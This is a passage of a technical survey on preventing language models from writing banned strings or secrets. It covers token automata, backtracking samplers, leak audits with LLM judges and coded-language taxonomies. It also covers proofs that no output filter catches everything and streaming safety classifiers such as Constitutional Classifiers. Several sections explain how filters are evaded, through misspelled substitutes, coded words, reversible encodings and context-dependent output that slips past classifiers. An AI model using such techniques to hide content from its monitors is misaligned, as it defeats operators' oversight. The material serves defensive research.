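If another "c" follows "ca", the automaton moves to state 1 and not to state 0, because the new "c" could start another "cat".

Before the model picks a token, the software runs the characters of every candidate through the automaton, starting from the current state. If any character completes the banned string, the software sets that token's probability to zero.

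| Tokens so far | State | Candidate | States along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | "cat" | 1, 2, banned | blocked |
| "c" | 1 | "at" | 2, banned | blocked |
| "ca" | 2 | "t" | banned | blocked |
| "edu" + "ca" | 2 | "tion" | banned at the first letter | blocked |
| "h" | 0 | "at" | 0, 0 | allowed |
| "ca" | 2 | "r" | 0 | allowed |

A sequence ban on "c" + "at" would miss "ca" + "t", but the automaton stops both. It also stops "ca" + "tion", where the last token runs past the end of the banned string. To catch this, the software has to check after every character, because the text no longer ends with "cat" by the end of "tion".

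This check catches every segmentation of a banned string. In any text that contains "cat", some token contains the final "t", and the automaton reaches the banned state while reading that token. For "banned", seven states replace a list of all ten segmentations in the small vocabulary used earlier. The model can always continue, because after "ca" it can still write any character except "t".

For "cat", the software needs only three lists of blocked tokens, one for each state. All three lists include every token that contains "cat". The list for state 1 adds tokens that begin with "at", and the list for state 2 adds tokens that begin with "t".

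The drawback is that the automaton acts only at the last possible moment. If "catatonic" is banned, a model can still write "catatoni" and must then continue with a letter other than "c", so "catatonik" is a likely result. The step-by-step vowel bans of Melcer and colleagues, which produced "unches", have the same problem.

### Lists, whole words and bytes

A single automaton can detect every string on a list. The standard construction, the Aho–Corasick algorithm, stores the strings in a trie and gives each state a fallback for when the next character doesn't fit. Suppose the list contains "scan" and "cat", and the text so far ends with "sca". If "t" comes next, the text can't complete "scan", but the "ca" could still be the start of "cat". The automaton falls back from "sca" to "ca", reads the "t" and finds the match. It needs at most one state for each character in the listed strings, plus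 the starting state.

Xu and Bouyarmane use the same algorithm for lists of permitted names. They search the trie for every token in the vocabulary and store the valid tokens for each state in advance. With Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, this takes 30 to 67 milliseconds for lists of up to 100,000 names, and looking up the valid tokens at each step takes 0.65 microseconds. These timings don't directly apply to bans, because a list of permitted names soon leaves only 10 to 100 valid tokens, while a ban leaves nearly the whole vocabulary. For a ban, it makes more sense to store the blocked tokens.

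Banning a whole word is harder than banning a string. An automaton that blocks the string "cat" also blocks "education" and "scatter". To block only the word, it has to check for letters before the "c" and after the "t". It has already read the character before the "c", but when the model has just written "cat", the next character doesn't exist yet. The automaton therefore has to allow "cat" and then block whatever would end the word, such as a space, a full stop or the end of the text. This pushes the model towards variants of the word, because it has to add another letter and may produce "cats", "catalogue" or "catt". Backtracking avoids this problem because the software can check how the word ends before deleting anything.

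The automaton should read bytes instead of characters, because some tokens hold only part of a character. An em dash consists of the bytes E2, 80 and 94. After E2 and 80, the automaton blocks 94 but allows 93, which would complete an en dash. This prevents a model from building an em dash out of single-byte tokens, which the 54-token list from the em dash script left available.

Several inputs can also lead to the same state. If the automaton moves to state 1 after "c", "C" or the two bytes of the Cyrillic "с", the ban covers the capital and this look-alike. Like any look-alike table, it also blocks harmless words that match.

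In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025) convert a language model into one that writes byte by byte, without retraining it. To find the probability of a piece of text, their method adds up the probabilities of all canonical token sequences whose text begins with it, including those whose last token runs past its end. From these sums it derives the probability of each possible next byte. A ban could then block the byte that would complete a banned string, without checking any tokens, but by then it would be too late for the model to choose another word. Phan and colleagues developed the method for completing code and combining models, and they didn't test it on bans.

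### From letters to tokens

Checking every token at every step would be slow with a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, show how to do this work in advance. They use a transducer, which is an automaton that also produces output. The method has three steps:

1. Build a transducer for the model's vocabulary that reads tokens and outputs their characters.
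2. Build an automaton that accepts only permitted text.
3. Combine them by feeding the transducer's output into the automaton. This operation, called composition, produces a new automaton that reads tokens directly.

The new automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the decoded text is permitted. In one example, the permitted text is "foo" repeated any number of times and followed by "d", and the vocabulary is "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food". The automaton accepts "foofood" as "foo" + "food" or as "f" + "oo" + "food". The token "food" covers both the last repetition and the "d", so tokens don't have to match the parts of the rule.

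The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so an operator can build it once per model and reuse it for every ban. The text automaton doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so it stays the same when the operator changes models.

Koo and colleagues wrote their rules for required formats, such as dates or structured data. On a set of science questions, the automaton raised the share of the two-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers that had the required format from 9% to 100%. Compiling a rule took a few milliseconds at most, about 7,000 times faster than with an earlier system called Outlines, and applying it took a few microseconds per token.

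A ban needs the opposite kind of rule, which accepts every text except those containing the string. Where a rule allows almost any character, the combined automaton has a separate transition for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues replace these transitions with a few stored masks, each covering a large group of tokens. A ban makes the problem worse because almost every state allows almost any character, so the software would need such masks throughout.

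### Allowing only canonical tokens

Another approach is to forbid non-canonical segmentations, so that each text has only one token sequence. In the small vocabulary with ten ways to write "banned", the canonical segmentation is the single token for the whole word. Banning that token would then be enough, because the canonical rule blocks the other nine segmentations.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, developed such a rule to address a pricing problem. Providers charge by the token, so two users can pay different prices for the same text. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence into the same German text twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

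They prove for three common types of tokenizer that a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever token comes next. The software can therefore enforce the rule one token at a time. To avoid testing the whole vocabulary, it adds a random number to each token's log-probability, ranks the tokens by the result and takes the highest one that keeps the sequence canonical. This gives the same probabilities as blocking every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and renormalising, and usually needs only one or two tests.

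Without the rule, 5% to 29% of the outputs in German from a Llama and a Qwen model were non-canonical, depending on the task. Each token took roughly 0.02 seconds, and the rule added at most 0.003 seconds. Quality fell slightly, for example from 0.72 to 0.70 on a translation score for the Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Chatzi and colleagues also found that non-canonical segmentations tend to repeat. In 88% of the cases where GPT-4o mini wrote a word in non-canonical tokens during a longer translation, it used the same tokens every time the word came up again. No ban was in place, but if models behave the same way under one, a name that leaks once through fragments will probably leak again through the same fragments. A rule that allows only canonical tokenizations would prevent the first leak.

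Under the rule, the operator still has to maintain a list, because a leading space, a capital letter or a quotation mark can change a word's canonical segmentation. Each of the 40 tokens that contain an em dash can be canonical in some contexts, so the operator would have to find them all.

The test for canonical text also makes mistakes with tokenizers that first split text at spaces and punctuation. Vieira and colleagues added a list of exceptions for such cases, but it occasionally let non-canonical pairs through. That hardly matters for predicting text better, which was their purpose, but under a ban any such pair could be part of a leak. The proof by Chatzi and colleagues covers this kind of splitting only under certain conditions, and the two newlines that GPT-2 keeps separate only when more text follows also seem to be an exception to it.

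The canonical rule also does not help the model choose a better word. In the "Once upon a" example, it would block "ime" after " t" but not the misspelling "tyme", which has its own canonical segmentation.

When a text automaton is already in place, the canonical rule adds no protection against literal leaks, but it could keep the model's output in the kind of tokens the model saw in training. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) shows how to apply both at once. With the tokens "a", "b", "ab" and "aba", there are six ways to write "abaab". The text automaton alone would accept all six, but the combined automaton accepts only the one the tokenizer would produce, which is "aba" + "ab" if the tokenizer always takes the longest match. The paper also proves that build time grows only polynomially with the size of the text automaton and the vocabulary, even for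 byte-pair encoding, which doesn't merge from left to right.

### Deleting the string and sampling again

Backtracking lets the model finish a banned string before doing anything about it. The Antislop sampler by Paech and colleagues works as follows:

1. Search the generated text for banned words, phrases and patterns.
2. When one appears, return to the token where it begins.
3. Lower the probability of that token.
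4. Sample again from that point.

The new probability of the token is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At full strength, the probability falls to a ten-billionth of its old value, which is equivalent to a logit bias of about −23. At a strength of 0.2, it falls to a hundredth.

The sampler also applies a filter called min-p, which removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This lets a banned word through when there is no good alternative. In an example from the paper, "tapestry" is banned at a strength of 0.2, min-p is 0.1, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model writes "The art of Tapestry". At that position, "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely token, "Mural", has 0.0005. The sampler goes back and lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099,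 but "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so min-p removes it and the model writes "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores the violation at this position to avoid repeating the same step forever.

At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and the model would choose "Mural" about five times in six. In a test with real prompts, however, the same strength suppressed about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories but still let the model use them when the prompt required them.

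A ban meant to protect a secret needs to be set to full strength. The published settings also include an option for cases where the sampler finds no acceptable replacement. If the option is off, the banned text can stay in the output. If it is on, the sampler gradually relaxes its filters until it finds a permitted token or runs out of candidates. A strict ban would also have to handle running out of candidates, for example by stopping the output.

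Backtracking blocks much less harmless text than a token ban. A token ban on "catatonic" may block "cat" throughout the text, but a backtracking sampler penalises the "cat" token only at the position where it led to "catatonic".

The difference is large for long lists. Paech and colleagues tested lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns on Gemma-3-12B, with 1,000 stories for each setting. At full strength, the sampler removed all the listed patterns, even with 8,000 on the list. GPT-5 scored the writing slightly above the 68 out of 100 that Gemma got without a ban, compared with 28 for token banning. With rules for constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y", the sampler also eliminated them from Qwen3-4B's output.

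The main drawback is slower generation, because the model has to rewrite everything it deletes. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because few operators need such long lists. Part of the slowdown comes from the version they tested, which works through an API and checks the text only after each chunk. To avoid the delay, they trained a Gemma model on the sampler's corrections. It ran without backtracking but removed only 83% to 92% of the listed patterns.

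### What the 100% leaves out

Paech and colleagues measured suppression by how often the listed patterns appeared, so replacing a banned phrase with a near-variant counted as a success. Their matching ignores capitalization but requires whole words. A ban on "tapestry" therefore doesn't cover "tapestries" unless that is also on the list. Matching is looser for longer phrases because the software first removes common function words. The entry "voice barely whisper" covers both "voice barely above a whisper" and "voice was barely a whisper", but not "voice hardly more than a whisper".

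To catch such substitutes, the software can analyse the output again after the first round of bans and add any newly overused phrases to the list. But in the published settings for 2,000 patterns, the quota for new entries is zero. The paper doesn't report how many substitutes appeared. There were probably few misspellings, since the writing score included spelling and didn't fall.

For a style ban, a substitute is harmless unless it becomes just as overused. In the Taboo experiment, however, a substitute can defeat the purpose of the ban. Candussio and colleagues also used backtracking, but they blocked the first token of the offending word outright at that position. If the model then started the same word with a different token, the software would detect the word again and block that token too.

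Backtracking kept the forbidden words out, but the word to be guessed wasn't on the list, and nobody had told the models to avoid it. When gpt-oss-20b was allowed to reason before answering, 97.4% of its descriptions followed the rules with only an instruction in the prompt, compared with 87.1% with backtracking. Almost all the failures with backtracking gave away the answer, because blocking the related words often left it as the most direct word available.

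### How far to go back

Melcer and colleagues point out that several methods for avoiding banned text follow the same procedure and differ mainly in how far they go back after a violation. Step-by-step blocking removes only the token that completed the banned string. The Antislop sampler returns to the string's first token. Rejection sampling discards the whole text and starts again.

Rejection sampling preserves the right proportions among the permitted texts, but it quickly becomes impractical. If each token has a probability $p$ of causing a violation, a text of $d$ tokens succeeds with probability $(1-p)^d$, so the model needs on average

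$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^d}$$

attempts. For 200 tokens and a risk of 1% per token, that is about seven attempts. At 5% per token, it is more than 28,000.

ASAp also returns to the beginning after a failure, but it subtracts the probability of the failed text from the steps that led to it. The model then can't write the same text again and is less likely to start in the same way. This helps when a few texts account for most violations. If there are many ways to violate the ban, ASAp has to find them one at a time.

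Melcer and colleagues' method, approximately aligned decoding (AprAD), updates the probabilities in the same way but is designed to keep most of the text. It goes through the failed text from the start and compares each token's new probability with its old one. If the new probability is at least as high, the token stays. Otherwise, the token stays with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. At the first token that isn't kept, the software chooses a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and the model continues from there.

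Suppose a prompt ends with "He sat there", and the model gives " silent" a probability of 50%, " still" 10% and " cat" 40%. After " cat", "atonic" follows 99% of the time, and "catatonic" is banned. When the model writes "catatonic", AprAD subtracts that word's probability of 39.6% (99% of 40%) from the 40% for " cat" and renormalises, which leaves " cat" with 0.7%. AprAD therefore keeps " cat" with a probability of 0.7/40, or 1.7%. Otherwise the model writes " silent" or " still" instead. The table shows how often each continuation would appear under each method.

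| Method | Goes back to | " silent" | " still" | " cat" + another ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step blocking | the last token of the string | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Antislop at full strength | the first token of the string | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% |
| AprAD | a variable point, here usually " cat" | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ASAp or rejection sampling | the beginning | 82.8% | 16.6% | 0.7% |

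Step-by-step blocking leaves 40% of the texts with " cat" and an ending that the model would normally almost never choose, which is how misspellings arise. Going back to the start of the word lets the model choose between whole words again, and the freed probability goes to " silent" and " still" in their usual proportions.

Sometimes backtracking to the start of the banned word doesn't go far enough. If the model has written "an" and then the banned "elephant", any replacement directly after "an" has to begin with a vowel sound. AprAD can go back past the article and change it too. It tends to return to recent points where several continuations were plausible, and it keeps words that the model gave a probability near 1.

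AprAD is still an approximation, because it corrects the probabilities only after a violation. In the simulation with random three-letter strings, its divergence from the ideal distribution was at most 0.154, less than half the highest figure for step-by-step blocking. ASAp's divergence was no larger than sampling noise.

The amount of extra work going back takes depends on how often the model breaks the ban. The table compares the vowel experiment with a programming test in which the ban covered names that don't exist in the code or its libraries. The programming results are for the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 on the 233 tasks where the methods produced different code.

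| Method | Model calls per token, vowel ban | Model calls per token, code | Code that passed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.00 | 1.00 | 21.4% |
| Step-by-step blocking | 1.00 | 1.01 | 22.1% |
| AprAD | 4.20 | 1.08 | 25.9% |
| ASAp | 321 | 1.56 | 26.1% |

The figure of 321 is so high because ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 calls after only a few words, before finishing an answer. A ban on a few words is probably closer to the programming test, because most of the text never comes near a violation. There, AprAD passed almost as many tests as ASAp and needed only 8% more model calls than generation without a ban.

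Other methods look ahead instead of going back. They estimate how likely each possible beginning is to lead to a violation and lower its probability in advance. One way to make this estimate is to sample several continuations. Another is to train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and combine it with an automaton for the ban, which makes the risk easy to calculate. According to Melcer and colleagues, these estimates become inaccurate when almost any continuation would soon break the ban, as when a common vowel is banned.

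The vowel experiment shows the effect of going further back. Asked to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without "a", the model wrote about "computionl modeles" under step-by-step blocking. With AprAD, it began "The history of intelligent technology unfolds through key milestones in computing", avoiding the letter by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "intelligent technology". AprAD still produced some odd spellings, such as "lilac valms" and a knight called Sir Gavr in its story without "e".

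## Testing for leaks and checking for meaning

A working string ban reduces exact matches to zero, even if the text still reveals what the ban was meant to hide. To find out what the ban achieves, an auditor has to search for progressively looser matches and then check the text's meaning.

### Five levels of leak

Suppose the prompt of a company's support chatbot contains an internal memo about a planned merger. The operator bans the tokens "merger" and " merger". An auditor asks the chatbot 1,000 questions about the company's future, once without the ban and once with it, and examines both sets of answers at five levels.

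1. Exact string: the auditor searches for "merger", letter for letter.
2. Normalised string: the software first converts capitals, look-alikes and invisible characters to a standard form, so the search also finds "Merger".
3. Lemma or edit distance: the search adds inflected forms and words one edit away, such as "mergers", "merged" and "mergr".
4. Translation: the search adds equivalents in other languages, such as the German "Zusammenschluss".
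5. Meaning: a judge, usually another language model, reads every answer and decides whether it reveals the plan.

In the table of invented results, the match counts in the first four rows are cumulative. The last two rows are separate counts over all the answers.

| Level | No ban | With ban |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 350 | 10 |
| Normalised string | 365 | 40 |
| Lemma or one edit | 395 | 110 |
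| Translation | 396 | 115 |
| Meaning, judge's raw count | 440 | 310 |
| Meaning, corrected for the judge's errors | 400 | 300 |

Measured by the exact string, the ban removed 97% of the leaks. Measured by meaning, it removed 25%.

A match is not always a leak. "You can merge your two accounts in the settings" matches at the third level, and so does "We don't comment on mergers". Suppose the auditor reads the 115 matching answers and finds that 85 reveal the plan. The corrected total is 300, so about 215 answers reveal it without using any listed form of the word, for example by saying that the two companies will become one in the spring.

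### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss leaks and raise false alarms. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of revealing answers that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of harmless answers that it lets pass. If $\theta$ is the true share of revealing answers, the judge flags a share of

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for $\theta$, a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

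$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

To estimate the two rates, people have to label some answers themselves. In the audit, they label 100 revealing and 100 harmless answers from each run. With the ban in place, the judge flags 80 of the revealing answers and 10 of the harmless ones. It flagged 310 answers in total, so

$$\theta=\frac{0.31+0.90-1}{0.90+0.80-1}=\frac{0.21}{0.70}=0.30$$

The judge missed 60 leaks and raised 70 false alarms. Its raw count of 310 was close to the corrected count of 300 only because these errors nearly cancelled out.

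Without the ban, the judge flags 95 of the 100 revealing answers, because most of them contain the word "merger" and are easy to spot. The correction then gives 0.34/0.85, or 40%. If the auditor had measured the judge's error rates only on this run and used them for both runs, the estimate for the banned run would have been 24.7%, and the ban would have seemed to prevent 153 leaks instead of 100.

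Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates in this way can reverse the result of a comparison. In the study, judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. The correction divides by a number that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, that number was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error, so with a weak judge the correction can make the estimate worse.

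The corrected figures are also less precise than they look. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 38% with the ban and 34% to 46% without it. The difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points, so the audit is only weak evidence that the ban hid anything. About three quarters of the variance in the banned run comes from the small number of human labels, so labelling more answers would reduce it more than generating more.

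### Baseline, variant list and quality

Ten exact matches in 1,000 answers could mean that the ban blocks nearly every use of the word, or that the model would rarely have used it anyway. Only the run without the ban can show which is true. It also shows how many matches are harmless background, such as the advice on merging accounts. Both runs need the same questions and sampling settings, or the difference between them may not be due to the ban.

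The auditor should finalize the list of variants before reading any answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to add each substitute that appears in the banned run, which makes the ban look worse, or to drop forms that seem unimportant, which makes it look better. Any form discovered later can go on the list for the next audit, with fresh answers from both runs.

Quality scores are necessary because a ban can prevent leaks by ruining the text or making the chatbot useless. They also help show how useful leaked content is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two attacks that made it disguise its output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, which means many of the disguised answers were wrong.

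A leak can also be partial. Cunningham and colleagues graded answers against a list of criteria and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many of them as an unprotected model's answer did. In the merger audit, the judge could check separately for the partner's name, the price and the date. A disguised word leaks only if somebody understands it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of the coded words that social media users adopt to avoid moderation, proposes a way to measure when readers still understand them.

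### A taxonomy of coded language

People have found many ways to avoid a word and still be understood. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort them into 11 classes with 33 subclasses. The classes depend on how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it, not on the topic or motive.

The researchers drafted a set of classes from six existing schemes and linguistic theory, then tried it on 300 posts. They added classes for expressions that didn't fit, merged overlapping classes, and stopped when another 300 posts required no new class.

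They then collected 2,000 English posts, 1,400 from TikTok and 600 from Bluesky, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Some contained words that often appear in coded language, and the rest were a random sample. Two annotators marked every coded expression before assigning it to a class, so an expression did not have to fit the taxonomy to count. They agreed well on which posts contained coded language, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After settling their disagreements, they found it in 44.8% of the posts. This share doesn't measure how common coded language is on the platforms, because the researchers deliberately looked for it.

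The table shows how well GPT-5.4 detected each class when its prompt included the taxonomy. "Posts flagged" is the share of posts containing an expression of that class that the model flagged for any reason. "Expressions found" is the share of expressions it pointed to. The last column shows what a string rule could do.

| Class | Example | Posts flagged | Expressions found | String rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
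| Altered spelling | "dr*g" for "drug" | 94% | 90% | Catches most |
| Similar sound | "not see" for "Nazi" | 76% | 69% | Catches some, with false alarms |
| Abbreviation | "DV" for "domestic violence" | 72% | 62% | Only listed forms |
| Cipher or code | numbers for letters | 95% | 45% | Only known codes |
| Ordinary word with an agreed meaning | "accountant" for "sex worker" | 71% | 57% | Out of reach |
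| New word formation | "covidiot" | 82% | 53% | Some, if the stem survives |
| Alias | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 100% | 91% | Out of reach |
| Euphemism or vague description | "passed away" for "died" | 76% | 59% | Out of reach |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for "cocaine" | 93% | 68% | Out of reach |
| Emoji and symbols | a leaf for cannabis | 93% | 57% | Only listed symbols |
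| Other language or script | "muerte" for "death" | 80% | 31% | Only listed translations |

No rule can derive four of the classes from the banned word, because they use ordinary words in their ordinary spelling. An operator who learns that "snow" stands for "cocaine" can add it to the list, but the ban would also block weather reports. Descriptions are even harder to ban because there are endless ways to describe something. The four classes make up 452 of the 1,737 coded expressions in the data, or 26%. The share could be quite different for a language model under a ban, because it has no community of readers who already know the code.

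The model flagged 95% of posts with ciphers but found only 45% of the ciphers. Those 63 posts contained 138 ciphers, so finding about one in each flagged post would produce both figures. Some classes are also small, with only ten posts that switched language or script and 29 that used an alias.

With the taxonomy in its prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 77% of all posts with coded language and 10% of those without, rates close to those of the invented judge in the merger audit. Without the taxonomy, it flagged 60% and 7%. The taxonomy helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 less, and some of the older, narrower taxonomies made detection worse than using no taxonomy.

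The error rates varied widely by language. Firoozfar and colleagues also tested the models on 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews from Wan, Li and Huang (2026), *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. The most common disguise in that collection is replacing words with others that sound alike. GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of the coded reviews, and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 79%. In Wan, Li and Huang's own tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B found 43% of the coded reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92%, but a third of its flags were false alarms. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates in one language apply to another.

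### Why no filter can catch everything

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two main arguments that no filter can reliably detect forbidden meaning, however good its model of language.

The first applies to outputs that are programs or step-by-step instructions, whose meaning depends on what happens when someone runs or follows them. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, a filter that could always determine whether a program prints a secret could also be used to determine whether any program finishes. Someone could suppress the program's output and add a last line that prints the secret, and the new program would print the secret exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for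 every program, so the filter's problem is undecidable.

This proof assumes programs have unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real computers and outputs are finite, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, although checking what a program does remains hard in practice.

Their second argument covers texts of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user specifies to its output.
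- A transformed text is still forbidden if its reader can reverse the transformation.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the reader can reverse.

A reversible encoding can change every string in a text without losing any content. Suppose a filter permits "The weather is fine" and forbids "The merger is on". Some reversible rule swaps these two sentences. If the reader has that rule, the weather sentence carries the forbidden content, so the filter has to forbid it too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

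Filters that judge each answer separately can also fail because a user can combine harmless answers into something forbidden. Even a choice between two permitted answers conveys one bit of information, which is enough to reveal whether a merger is planned.

A later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), proves a result that is stronger in one respect. For any language model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. This holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. It shows only that such models are possible, and the researchers say that the models in their main proof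 behave in a contrived way.

All these results concern the worst case, but a practical filter only needs a low error rate on the outputs a model is likely to write. In the merger audit, nobody had agreed on a code with the chatbot. The 215 answers that escaped the string search were ordinary sentences that any reader could understand, and a good judge could catch most of them, even though some other text would defeat it.

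The assumptions also leave room for better filters. A user normally has to describe the transformation in the prompt, which a filter can also read. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result about outputs doesn't cover filters that read the prompt. Models also make mistakes when they disguise text, as the science questions showed, though a model that can run code would make fewer.

This reply is weaker against a determined user, who can make unusual outputs likely. An error rate measured on ordinary conversations is of little use against such a user. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to treat the problem as one of computer security, by limiting what a model can access and monitoring its users.

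### Checking meaning while the model writes

A classifier can check the meaning of a text during generation and stop the output when its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three designs on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The first two are a separate guard model of the same size and a probe that reads the generating model's hidden states. The third, their own, adds a small trained adapter to the generating model's upper layers and runs it alongside the normal computation.

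The classifiers' thresholds were each set to flag either 5% or 1% of safe answers in a validation set, and the classifiers were then tested on 813 unsafe answers.

| | Separate guard | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers detected, 5% false alarms | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Unsafe answers detected, 1% false alarms | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay, 5% false alarms | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
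| Median delay, 1% false alarms | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Extra time per token | 86% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Extra memory | 2,049 MiB | 6 MiB | 9 MiB |

A 1% false-alarm rate is high when leaks are rare. If one answer in 1,000 leaks, a classifier with the adapter's figures would block about 17 harmless answers for each leak it caught.

The delay matters most for secrets. Five tokens are enough to write a name, so an operator who shows the text as the model writes it would have to hold back the last few words until the classifier has checked them.

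A classifier can reduce the delay by predicting whether a text will become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained one on unfinished answers. They had four models each write four continuations of every unfinished answer and used the continuations' average harmfulness as the target score. On the same 813 unsafe answers, their largest version flagged 92.6% before the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless answers worded like unsafe ones.

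"On time" is generous here, because a secret could leak before its sentence ends. The classifiers in this comparison took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. That is 24% to 97% of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to generate a token, but only 2% to 10% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The 86% in the first comparison is therefore high partly because the guard was as large as the model it guarded.

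Anthropic has published figures from real use. Its first system, which Sharma and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware that collects such figures, reports that the system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The system also used 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

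Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the output classifier with text that only made sense together with the prompt. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the output in the context of the conversation. To save computation, they put a simpler check in front of it. In the final version this check is a probe, which passes only about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier. The table compares how much computation the systems use, with the older design set to 100.

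| System | Relative cost | Serious failures found, per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The failure rates are based on 13, two, five and one successful attacks, so the differences between the last three systems could be due to chance. The drop in added compute is much clearer. *Exstill* cites an Anthropic estimate that the newer system adds about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

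These classifiers learned to recognise broad kinds of harm, such as help with weapons, from large sets of examples. None of the studies tested one on a single operator's secret. A classifier for the merger would need information about the merger, and the operator would have to measure the classifier's error rates from scratch.
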